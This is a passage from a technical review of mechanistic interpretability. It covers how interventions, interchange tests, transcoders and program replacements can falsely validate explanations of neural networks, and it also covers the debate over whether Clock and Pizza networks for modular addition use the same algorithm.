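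Failing the test is also ambiguous, because the direction that best predicts a concept may not be the one that later layers read. If they read a direction u, the edit changes their input by (t − r)(u·w)/‖w‖², which is zero when u and w are perpendicular. Self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the edit, can also hide an effect.

Researchers have more ways to find a positive result when they can choose where to edit. In *Circuit Tracing*, which describes Anthropic's method for studying language models, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) usually change a group of related directions together. They try several layers, use the one with the largest effect, and check whether other quantities rise or fall as expected. They call this validation very coarse. A stricter version would choose the layer using one set of prompts and test it on another.

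### Interchange interventions and flexible mappings

An interchange intervention replaces a value inside the network with the value from a run on another input, so the researcher doesn't have to choose the new value's size. The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of exchanges after which the network gives the output that the proposed algorithm predicts. To compare an original network with its simplified version, researchers can test both against the same algorithm, or make the same exchanges in both and see whether they respond alike.

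The first approach needs a mapping from the algorithm's variables to parts of the hidden state. Researchers often use gradient descent to find the rotation that gives the highest interchange accuracy. Even a rotation can produce a false pass. Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute that began when Makelov and colleagues warned that these interchanges can activate dormant pathways, which are connections the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs.

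Suppose a network has three hidden units. The first, h₁, holds the concept's value, 0 or 1, but doesn't affect the answer. The second, h₂, is 0 on all ordinary inputs. The third, h₃, also holds the concept's value. The network answers "yes" when h₃ + 2h₂ is greater than 0.5, so on ordinary inputs the answer depends only on h₃. A researcher proposes that the concept lies along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, and exchanges the part of the state in that direction.

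| Base concept | Source concept | Base state | State after the exchange | h₃ + 2h₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0, 1) | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0 | No |

Both answers follow the source, so the proposal has perfect interchange accuracy, although neither of the first two units affects the answer on ordinary inputs. The exchange moved information from the first unit, which no later unit takes as input, into the second, which never varies on ordinary inputs. Checking whether the states after the exchange resemble ordinary ones would expose the problem, because the second unit should always be 0.

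Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping can be any invertible function, not just a rotation, almost any algorithm for the task can be made to fit almost any network that solves it. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different hidden states, and that every layer has some state leading to each possible output.

The reason is roughly that each hidden state identifies its input, so the mapping can rearrange the states into a code in which the first few numbers are the algorithm's variables. Exchanging those numbers usually creates a code that no real input produces. The mapping can assign that code to any unused hidden state, including one from which the network gives the required answer. The match with the algorithm then comes from the mapping rather than from how the network computes.

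The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but the experiments also tested a network with random weights. In one experiment, a small network received four vectors and had to output whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" were both true or both false. With linear mappings, algorithms that compute these equalities as intermediate steps scored much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seems to show where the network computes them. With a flexible mapping, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer, and even the network with random weights scored over 80 percent.

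One algorithm, which copies the first vector, was an exception and stayed at about 50 percent with every mapping. Sutter and colleagues think the flexible mapping, itself a neural network, was too small for this algorithm. So in practice a mapping of limited size can't fit every algorithm, even if a perfect mapping exists.

The second experiment used "Mary and John" sentences. The proposed algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks the right one. Of the Pythia models tested, which had from 31 to 410 million weights, only the two largest had learned the task. Flexible mappings fitted the algorithm to all the models, and did so perfectly for versions with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training, but an eight-layer mapping gave nearly perfect scores at every stage, including before training. Scores from linear mappings followed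 the model's accuracy more closely but sometimes exceeded it, so these mappings may also compute part of the algorithm themselves.

Researchers can respond to these results in several ways. One is to test the mapping on new material. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, interchange accuracy was low, so the mapping had probably memorized facts about particular names. But the mappings did generalize to held-out examples when the data was split at random, so a random split isn't enough. Researchers can also fit the same kind of mapping to an untrained network and report the difference in accuracy between the trained and untrained networks.

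Another option is to restrict the mapping to linear functions, which Sutter and colleagues suggest when there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant quantities linearly. The test's value then depends on that assumption, which the test can't establish. Networks can also encode quantities nonlinearly, and a linear mapping would miss those.

Asiaee avoids the problem by fixing the mapping in advance. Each unit that the simplified network keeps is matched to the same unit in the original, so the agreement can't come from fitting the mapping. The resulting scores are much lower. With half the units in its last hidden layer replaced and no fine-tuning, ResNet-56 still classified 53.4 percent of images correctly, but it chose the same class as the original in only 36.9 percent of interchange trials.

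Even this agreement measures only whether the reduced network chooses the same class as the original, and the probabilities can change when the class doesn't. The margin bound also concerns only the chosen class. On handwritten digits, the networks reduced with Asiaee's two variance scores didn't differ significantly in how often they chose the original's class, but they did differ significantly in how closely their output probabilities matched the original's.

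A fixed mapping, however, shows only whether two networks respond alike, not whether either follows a particular algorithm. It also requires corresponding units, which a retrained network such as the NeuroSAT RNN doesn't have. After a direct swap or fine-tuning, a compromise is to fit a mapping on the original network, freeze it, and use it to test both networks on new inputs. If the simplified network fails, its mechanism may have changed, or its internal states may only have been rotated.

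### Running the explanation inside the network

If an explanation is precise enough, researchers can write it as a program and run it in place of part of the network. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) does this with a two-layer transformer for 2-SAT, which is satisfiability with two literals per clause. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the transformer classified 99.76 percent of test formulas correctly.

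By their account, the first layer works as a parser. At the second literal of each clause, attention goes mainly to that clause's two literals, so the vector there comes to represent the whole clause. In the second layer, 34 of the MLP's 512 hidden units account for nearly all of its effect. Five variables have 32 possible assignments, and each of the 34 units responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. All 34 push the answer towards "satisfiable", and strong activity in any one of them is enough to produce that answer. So the network seems to check a truth table rather than search for a solution.

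Palumbo and colleagues wrote two versions of this explanation. In the simpler one, each unit has a list of assignments and is active if any of them satisfies the formula. The other describes each unit with a decision tree, which can also represent units that become less active when certain assignments satisfy the formula. The researchers observed this in some units.

The network uses vectors and the explanation uses symbols, so the test needs a way to translate between them. N₁, N₂ and N₃ are the three parts of the network, and E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the corresponding steps of the explanation. A function α turns a vector into symbols, and γ turns symbols back into a vector. For the parser, α₁ compares the vector at each clause with a typical vector for every possible clause and returns the clause whose typical vector is closest.

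The second step has component replaceability if, on nearly all inputs x, the network's answer matches

N₃(γ₂(E₂(α₁(N₁(x)))))

Here only the second part is replaced, and it receives input from the real first part. Prefix replaceability applies the same standard to

N₃(γ₂(E₂(E₁(x))))

where the explanation performs every step up to that point. This version detects errors that accumulate. If an explanation has ten steps and each is wrong on an independent 2 percent of inputs, all ten are right on only 82 percent.

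The parser's clauses matched those read from the network on every test formula, if we ignore the order of the two literals in each clause. Replacing the first layer changed the network's answer in about 4.2 percent of cases, so the typical vectors left out something that the second layer used. Because the clauses always matched, the component and prefix tests gave the same results at the next step.

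| Second step | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation predicts the wrong pattern of active units | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Replacement changes the answer, with amplification | 0.29% | 1.28% |
| Replacement changes the answer, without amplification | 13.5% | 24.9% |

All these figures are upper confidence limits. The simple lists predict the internal state worse but preserve the network's answer better, probably because they amount to a correct solver. A perfect solver's answers would differ from this network's on only the 0.24 percent of formulas that the network gets wrong, close to the 0.29 percent in the table.

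A solver that works nothing like the network could falsely pass the replacement test. It could find the right answer by its own method and then switch on one of the 34 units whenever the formula was satisfiable, which would preserve nearly all the answers. Comparing the pattern of active units would reveal the difference, so the test needs that comparison as well.

The last row concerns the strength of the signal. Under the explanation, a unit is active when its output exceeds 0.5, but γ₂ sets every active unit to 2 when it writes the pattern back. When Palumbo and colleagues dropped this amplification, the replacement changed many more answers. The explanation describes which units are active but not how active they are, and the final layer depends on both. It may still be right about the network's logic, but it works as a substitute for the component only with the stronger signal that the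 researchers supplied.

### Sparse substitutes for MLPs

Writing a program for every component isn't practical in a large language model, so researchers train substitutes that they hope will be easier to interpret. One such substitute, the transcoder, learns to predict an MLP's output from its input using hidden units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses transcoders to study GPT-2 Small, including how it determines that one number is greater than another. A transcoder can be much larger than the MLP it replaces, and is simpler only in that researchers have fewer active parts to consider on each input.

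Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If xₖ is the stream at layer k, the features there are

aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

where Eₖ is a matrix of learned weights and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is the sum of what all the features up to that layer write there:

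ŷₗ = Σₖ Dₖₗaₖ, for k ≤ ℓ

Training minimizes the squared difference between ŷₗ and the real output yₗ, plus a penalty of λ tanh(c‖Dᵢ‖aᵢ) for each feature i, where Dᵢ contains everything the feature writes, and λ and c are constants. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty on a strongly active feature hardly grows as the feature becomes more active, so the total penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features.

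The largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the model's MLPs with it, the most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of prompts. They tested only prompts where the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80 percent, so agreement on easy predictions would probably be higher. Some of the disagreement arises because errors compound from layer to layer, as they did with Balogh's linear maps.

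To analyze a single prompt, they therefore build a second, local replacement model. It copies the original's attention weights and normalization divisors on that prompt and holds them fixed. It also adds an error term at each layer, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's. These corrections guarantee that the local model reproduces the original's output exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the two use the same mechanism.

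The error terms also hide whatever the transcoder failed to capture. Researchers can trace a feature's activity back to earlier features and the prompt's tokens, but they can't trace an error term because it has no inputs. In one example, only 61 percent of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens through features, and the rest entered through error terms. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an oddly spelled request to write malware. Almost everything active on the misspelled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't tell how the model had recognized the request.

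Holding attention fixed also leaves part of the computation unexplained. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the tokens after "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Features that seem to mark the correct option turned up only in a separate investigation.

The best test is to make the same change in the local replacement model and the original, and compare the effects. One layer later, the effects point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical), but the researchers' normalized error, which reflects both size and direction, is already about 40 percent. The differences grow over further layers. Larger transcoders were worse at predicting the size of the effects, even though they reproduced the MLPs' outputs better. Ameisen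 and colleagues suspect that fixing the normalization divisors is partly responsible. Still, a substitute can become more accurate on ordinary inputs without responding more like the original when someone intervenes.

### When a transcoder learns a different mechanism

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple example in which the right mechanism is known. It comes from an informal note that describes its own results as very preliminary. The original network takes the absolute value of each number in its input:

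yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each output number therefore depends on only one input number. Most inputs are random, with each number either zero or between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs learns almost exactly the two ReLU terms for each number, as it should.

Olah then made 5 percent of the training inputs identical. The repeated input p has 1 in its first three positions and 0 everywhere else. Handling it with the original mechanism takes three active features, one for each nonzero number. But the transcoder can do it with one, by learning a feature that adds

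p · ReLU(λ(p·x) − b)

to the output. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the feature has the value 3 − 2 = 1 on the repeated input, so it writes p, which is the correct answer. The sparsity penalty favors this shortcut. In the experiment, the transcoder learned such a feature, and the ordinary features for the first three numbers shifted so that they no longer responded to p.

The original network treats p like any other input, so the transcoder has memorized something that the original did not. The two mechanisms give the same output on p itself, so measuring the transcoder's error there can't reveal the problem, but changing one number can. If the third number falls from 1 to 0.5, the correct output in the first three positions is (1, 1, 0.5). The feature's value falls to 0.5, so by itself it would write (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), as though the first two outputs depended on the third input.

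As a remedy, Olah proposes Jacobian matching, which adds a penalty for the squared difference between the original's Jacobian and the replacement's. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes in response to a small change in each input. At p, the original's Jacobian for the first three numbers has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while the memorizing feature's, with λ = 1, has 1s everywhere. The penalty is therefore 6, one for each wrong entry. Computing the whole table would take a lot of computation in a large model, but researchers can estimate the penalty by comparing how the original and the replacement respond to small random changes.

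In the toy model, this eliminated the memorizing feature, although the ordinary features remained slightly distorted. Training can also improve the Jacobian match artificially, with little loss of sparsity, by adding features that have large weights but are barely active. A perfect match may not be desirable. Olah expects real networks to spread each feature over several units that also serve other features, which adds many small entries to the Jacobian that an explanation should ignore.

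The example also suggests removing repeated inputs from the training data, since Olah found that memorization depended on how often the input was repeated and how strong the sparsity penalty was. But a transcoder might take a shortcut for other reasons too.

A cross-layer transcoder can skip a step. For example, suppose a two-layer network determines whether both a differs from b and c differs from d, where each input is 0 or 1. Its first layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), ReLU(c − d) and ReLU(d − c). Its second layer adds these up, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. A faithful transcoder would have one feature for each of these five units, and an average of 1.25 features would be active across the 16 possible inputs.

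A lookup table scores better on sparsity. It has 12 features in the first layer, one for each input in which at least one pair differs, and each feature writes the correct outputs for both layers. At most one feature is active on any input, and the average is 0.75. The table reproduces both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs but never computes the second step from the first.

Although no ordinary input distinguishes the two mechanisms, we can tell them apart by setting the first layer's results for a and b to zero in a run where both pairs differ. The original's answer changes from 1 to 0. The lookup table's answer stays at 1 because the table wrote it before the change.

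Ameisen and colleagues recognize the risk. On a prompt about capital cities, transcoders trained separately for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version showed a much shorter path without this reinforcement. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is less faithful if the reinforcement also happens in the original network.

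### More than one explanation can pass

Even strict tests may not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues tested algorithms on their tiny XOR network with interchange interventions, and 159 mappings passed. They also searched the network by starting with its circuits, which are subsets of its units and connections. They ran every circuit alone and found 85 that computed XOR without error. For each of these, they looked for ways to read its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. They found 45,543 in total, or about 536 per circuit.

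Most of these explanations are incompatible. Some describe different algorithms, while others place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. In further experiments, as the two hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation.

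Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always leave just one, since several can be equally simple. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest stricter criteria that would require an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and give a causal reason for whatever it leaves out.

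They also discuss the reply that an explanation can be useful without being unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world differently but make the same predictions. In the dispute about dormant pathways, Wu and colleagues similarly defended their method partly by arguing that its explanations still allowed researchers to predict and control the network's behavior.

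This reply is reasonable as long as the competing explanations make the same predictions about whatever the researcher wants to do. An engineer who needs to know whether the network will still compute XOR after losing a particular unit can use any explanation that predicts the result correctly. But explanations that have passed the same tests may predict different results for a replacement nobody has tried. One might imply that the replaced unit is essential and another that it does nothing. Researchers can then make the replacement to find out which is wrong.

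## Deciding whether two networks use the same algorithm: modular addition

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p, often a prime. For example, 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7, because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. Small networks learn this perfectly, and the algorithms they might use are short enough to write as formulas. Researchers still disagree about whether two such networks use the same algorithm, partly because they mean different things by "the same".

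The network treats each number as an arbitrary token, so it has to learn from examples how the numbers are related. Most of the experiments below use p = 59, which gives only 59², or 3,481, possible inputs, so researchers can test all of them.

### The Clock

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer had learned to add numbers as angles. It places the number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. Part of the embedding of a is therefore the pair (cos wa, sin wa). The network then combines two such pairs using the identities

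cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

The logit of each possible answer c is the inner product of this result with (cos wc, sin wc), which simplifies to cos w(a + b − c). This logit is 1 for the right answer and less than 1 for every other answer.

Modulo 7 with k = 1, neighboring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart. To add 5 and 4, start with their positions: 5 is at 257.1 degrees, or (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 is at 205.7 degrees, or (−0.90, −0.43). Applying the identities to these two points gives (−0.22, 0.97), which is at 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. The logit is 1 for the answer 2 and 0.62 for its neighbors 1 and 3.

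These identities multiply values from one number by values from the other. Attention can compute these products because it multiplies weights that depend on some tokens by values from other tokens.

### The Pizza

To see what happens without this kind of attention, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared a standard one-layer transformer with one in which every head always gives all positions the same weight. Both learned the task perfectly and placed the numbers on circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that only the standard one used the Clock, their name for the method Nanda and colleagues described.

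The other network used a method they named the Pizza. It starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

For a given sum, all the midpoints lie on one line through the center. The region closest to that line is a pair of opposite slices, and each pair corresponds to one answer.

To find the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle. This gives the same result on either side of the center, since a difference of 180 degrees becomes 360. Absolute values, which ReLU units can compute, are enough to do it approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. If the midpoint is (x, y), the network can compute

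u = |x| − |y| and v = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2

The inner product of (u, v) with (cos wc, sin wc) then gives a logit of about

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the midpoint is (−0.56, −0.70), so u is −0.14 and v is 0.79. The vector (u, v) is at about 100 degrees, and the closest number is again 2, at 102.9 degrees.

The circuits in trained networks approximate the doubling in a more complicated way. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running the MLP on every possible input, which shows what the MLP computes but not how. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) describe how to make the slices visible by sampling points from the plane of the circle, feeding them back into the network, and coloring each point by the network's answer.

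The Pizza's logit is the Clock's logit multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers being added are. The three sums below all equal 2 modulo 7. The lead is the gap between the right answer's logit and the next highest logit.

| Sum | Clock: right answer's logit | Clock: lead | Pizza: right answer's logit | Pizza: lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
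| 5 + 4 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| 6 + 3 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

The Pizza is therefore unreliable for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle. If two numbers were exactly opposite, their midpoint would be the center, and the sum could not be recovered from it. A network can avoid these errors by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

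### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into two measures. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in each number's embedding. It is the cosine similarity between the two gradients, averaged over many inputs and answers. The Pizza uses only the midpoint, so the gradients should be identical. In the Clock, the gradient for one number depends on the position of the other, so they usually differ. The network with constant attention scored 99.37 percent and the standard one 33.36 percent. However, constant attention treats both numbers alike, so that network's gradients might be nearly symmetric whatever algorithm it used.

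Distance irrelevance is the average standard deviation of the right answer's logit among inputs with the same difference a − b, divided by that logit's standard deviation over all inputs. A perfect Pizza scores 0, because its logit depends only on the difference. The network with constant attention scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85. In a perfect Clock, the logit never varies and the measure is undefined, so a real Clock's score depends on the pattern of its imperfections.

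Zhong and colleagues got better evidence by removing everything from the embeddings except one circle. In the network with constant attention, accuracy fell to 32.8 percent overall and to zero at particular differences between the two numbers, as expected if it uses the Pizza algorithm. The standard network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference.

Tested on one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the first network's logits, and the Clock formula about 75 percent. The Clock's figure is high because the formulas are similar. The average of |cos| is 2/π and the average of cos² is ½, so the best multiple of the Clock formula explains (2/π)²/½, or 81 percent, of the variation in a perfect Pizza. A researcher who tested only the Clock formula could easily mistake a Pizza for a noisy Clock.

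The same network also had three extra circles that help where the main ones are weak. Each one adds a term proportional to

−cos w(a − b) · cos w(a + b − c)

For 6 + 3 modulo 7, the first factor is 0.90, compared with 0.22 for the main circle. It's unclear how much these extra circles matter. Zhong and colleagues write that the extra circles play no significant role, because the three main circles reach 99.7 percent accuracy without them. But elsewhere they report 91.4 percent accuracy for the network with its first three circles.

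To test intermediate cases, they mixed the two kinds of attention:

attention used = α × learned attention + (1 − α) × constant attention

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with α chosen at random between 0 and 1. By the measures, networks of width 128 used the Pizza at low α and the Clock at high α, with a fairly sharp transition. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher α. The team suggests that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. Some networks may use the Pizza on some circles and the Clock on others.

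These results cover only part of what the networks learned, because Zhong and colleagues excluded networks whose embeddings didn't form clear circles. This left 34 percent of the one-layer networks and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers.

### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm. They compare this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us split a calculation into smaller ones. For example, 91 = 7 × 13, so we can find 50 + 51 modulo 91 from the sum's remainders on division by 7 and 13, which are 3 and 10. The only number from 0 to 90 with those remainders is 10.

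A prime such as 59 can't be split this way, but a circle can still group numbers approximately. At frequency 15, numbers that differ by 4 are almost at the same angle, because 15 × 4 = 60 is one more than 59. This circle gives the right answer a logit of 1, but answers that are off by 4 still get 0.994. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of nearly equivalent numbers an approximate coset.

Other frequencies group the numbers differently, so adding their logits separates the right answer from the rest. The main circles in Zhong's constant-attention network have frequencies equivalent to 3, 15 and 17. Under the Clock formula, these circles give the right answer a total logit of 3 and the best wrong answer, which is off by 20, a total of 1.94. The right answer therefore leads by 1.06 with three circles, compared with 0.006 with one.

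McCracken and colleagues estimate how many frequencies a network needs. Using some approximations, they find that with more than ln n randomly chosen frequencies, where n is the modulus, there is at least a 50 percent chance that every wrong answer scores about 0.16 per frequency lower than the right one. For n = 91, ln n is about 4.5. The number of frequencies in their trained MLPs and transformers grew roughly with the logarithm of n, except in MLPs with one hidden layer and no trained embedding. Those used about n/2 frequencies, and the researchers don't know why.

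They also made direct swaps. They trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, using many combinations of learning rate and weight decay and ten networks for each combination. In the first layer, they replaced the input to each unit's activation function with a fitted sum of two waves:

cos(2πfa/n + φ₁) + cos(2πfb/n + φ₂)

Here f is the unit's frequency, and φ₁ and φ₂ are its phases, which determine where the waves peak. They replaced the units in later layers with sums of similar waves, but in the transformers the sums also needed a term that depends directly on a + b. For most combinations of settings, all ten networks remained 100 percent accurate.

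This is good evidence that the networks share a lot of structure, including some that Zhong and colleagues had left out. For example, embeddings that were ordinary circles had looked irregular because a component of one circle was plotted against a component of another.

It is weaker evidence for a shared algorithm, because the definition of an approximate coset is very broad. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any unit with a sinusoidal response satisfies it. They also interpret opposite results as support. With n = 66, networks learned frequencies that form exact cosets more often than others, and the researchers take this as strong evidence for something like the remainder theorem. With n = 91, MLPs did not learn such frequencies more often, and the researchers take this as strong evidence that networks do the same thing for prime and composite numbers.

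McCracken and colleagues don't really conflict with Zhong and colleagues at this level of description, because they accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the features that the abstract algorithm uses. The two groups could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether two networks have the same algorithm, since Zhong's group defines an algorithm by how each circle works and McCracken's group defines it by how the circles combine.

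### One geometry

The second reply does contradict Zhong and colleagues at the level of circuits. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. Their argument starts from the same sum of two waves. If a unit's two phases are equal, its input is

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

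where φ is the shared phase and w is again 2πf/n. All such units with the same frequency respond to just two quantities, the same two that determine the Pizza's midpoint. Over all inputs, these quantities fill a disc. If the phases differ, the units can depend on all four of cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb, which describe a torus, the surface of a ring. A Clock that had already added the angles would instead produce a circle.

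Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds of networks of four kinds: transformers with constant attention, transformers with learned attention, MLPs that add the two embeddings, and MLPs that receive them side by side. At each frequency, the units formed a torus in the last kind and mostly a disc in the other three. The units also formed a disc in the network that Zhong and colleagues had published as their example of a Clock.

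The architecture largely determines this result for the two MLPs and the constant-attention network. These networks combine the embeddings linearly before the first activation function, so if the embeddings are circles, their combination must be a torus or a projection of one, such as a disc. The result is more informative for the learned-attention network, because it could have multiplied the embeddings first.

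The statistics for learned attention are mixed. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared architectures using maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different.

| Measure | Constant vs. learned attention | Adding vs. side-by-side MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Where each unit responds most | 0.034 | 0.289 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.208 | 1.249 |
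| Gradient symmetricity | 0.775 | 1.347 |

The transformers are very similar on the first measure, which supports the argument for a shared geometry. The appendix rates the difference between them on the last measure "very strong", although the main text concludes that they are very close on every measure. Neither of Zhong's measures always separated the two kinds of transformer, but on average the two kinds differed substantially in gradient symmetricity.

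The explanation may be that learned attention does a small amount of multiplication. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that some first-layer units in these networks also respond directly to a + b, and they describe attention as a weak nonlinearity. This response to a + b might contribute little to the variance but still affect the logits. The swaps by McCracken and colleagues removed it and usually preserved accuracy, which suggests that the networks don't need it to answer correctly. Measuring distance irrelevance before and after the same swap would show whether the response makes the logits more like a Clock's.

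*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) still uses the distinction, applying Zhong's measure, distance irrelevance, to networks trained with several learning rules to add modulo 31. Every network scored between 0.976 and 0.990, far from the Pizza's range. Adding Pizza terms to the usual trigonometric ones raised the explained variance by at most 0.0012, about as much as random noise did. But these scores don't establish that the networks are Clocks, because the side-by-side MLP, which uses no attention, also scores high on distance irrelevance.

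*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealized networks built from cosine waves, square waves or a mixture of the two all approach perfect accuracy as they get wider. Whether cosine and square waves count as different algorithms again depends on the level of description.

### Predictions that differ

We can make the disagreement more concrete by working out how idealized versions of the three networks would respond to the same changes.

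| Test | Clock (circle) | Pizza (disc) | Torus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sign of the state just before the MLP | Answer changes | No change | No change |
| Add a vector to one number's embedding and subtract it from the other's | Logits change | No change | Logits change |
| Keep one circle and test numbers on nearly opposite sides | Lead unaffected | Lead almost disappears | Lead mostly unaffected |
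| Keep one circle at frequency 15 and look at the closest wrong answers | Off by 4 | Off by 4 | Off by 4 |

Reversing the sign turns everything by 180 degrees. In the Clock, this moves the sum to the opposite side of the circle, so modulo 7 the answer changes from 2 to a tie between 5 and 6. The Pizza takes absolute values, so its answer stays the same. On the torus, each number moves by 180 degrees, which adds up to a full turn and leaves the sum unchanged.

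This test would be especially useful for transformers with learned attention. If reversing the state changes their answers, these networks work like the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues claim. If it makes almost no difference, they don't learn the Clock, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues claim. If the result is in between, "Clock" and "Pizza" would be better understood as the ends of a scale.

The second test shows why the idea of a shared geometry is limited. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the disc and the torus as one family because the disc is a linear projection of the torus. But the projection discards information about the individual numbers, so the two networks respond differently to changes in the embeddings.

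The shared abstract algorithm makes a clear prediction only in the last row, where all three networks agree. It predicts which wrong answers are likely, while the circuit determines which inputs are likely to produce them. Predicting how removing a circle would affect particular sums therefore requires the more detailed description, though the abstract one may be enough to estimate how many circles a network needs.

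### Transformers and Mamba

The same question arises for language models, where nobody has a complete formula for either network. Sun and Toneva propose an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an interpretation without first finding that interpretation, and demonstrate it on toy and pretrained language models. Comparing the models' features is a more common approach.

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) did this for transformers and Mamba, a language model architecture that uses state-space layers instead of attention. It decomposed the internal states of both with sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct the states themselves instead of predicting an MLP's output. It found that most features were similar in the two architectures.

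Similar features are limited evidence of a similar mechanism. The Clock and the Pizza both begin by representing numbers as points on circles, so comparing their embeddings would reveal the same features even though the next step is different. Two language models trained on similar text might share many features because both represent common words and topics.

Wang and colleagues therefore also compared the circuits that Mamba and transformers use for induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. An example is predicting "Potter" after "Harry" because the two words occurred together earlier in the text. They found that the circuits in Mamba and transformers have analogous structures.

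They found one difference, which they call "Off-by-One". Mamba writes a token's information into its recurrent state at the next token's position, a pattern they didn't find in transformers. An interchange intervention that copied states between matching positions could therefore fail in Mamba even if the two circuits do the same thing. As with the rotated two-unit network, the researcher would have to correct the mapping before concluding that the mechanisms differ.
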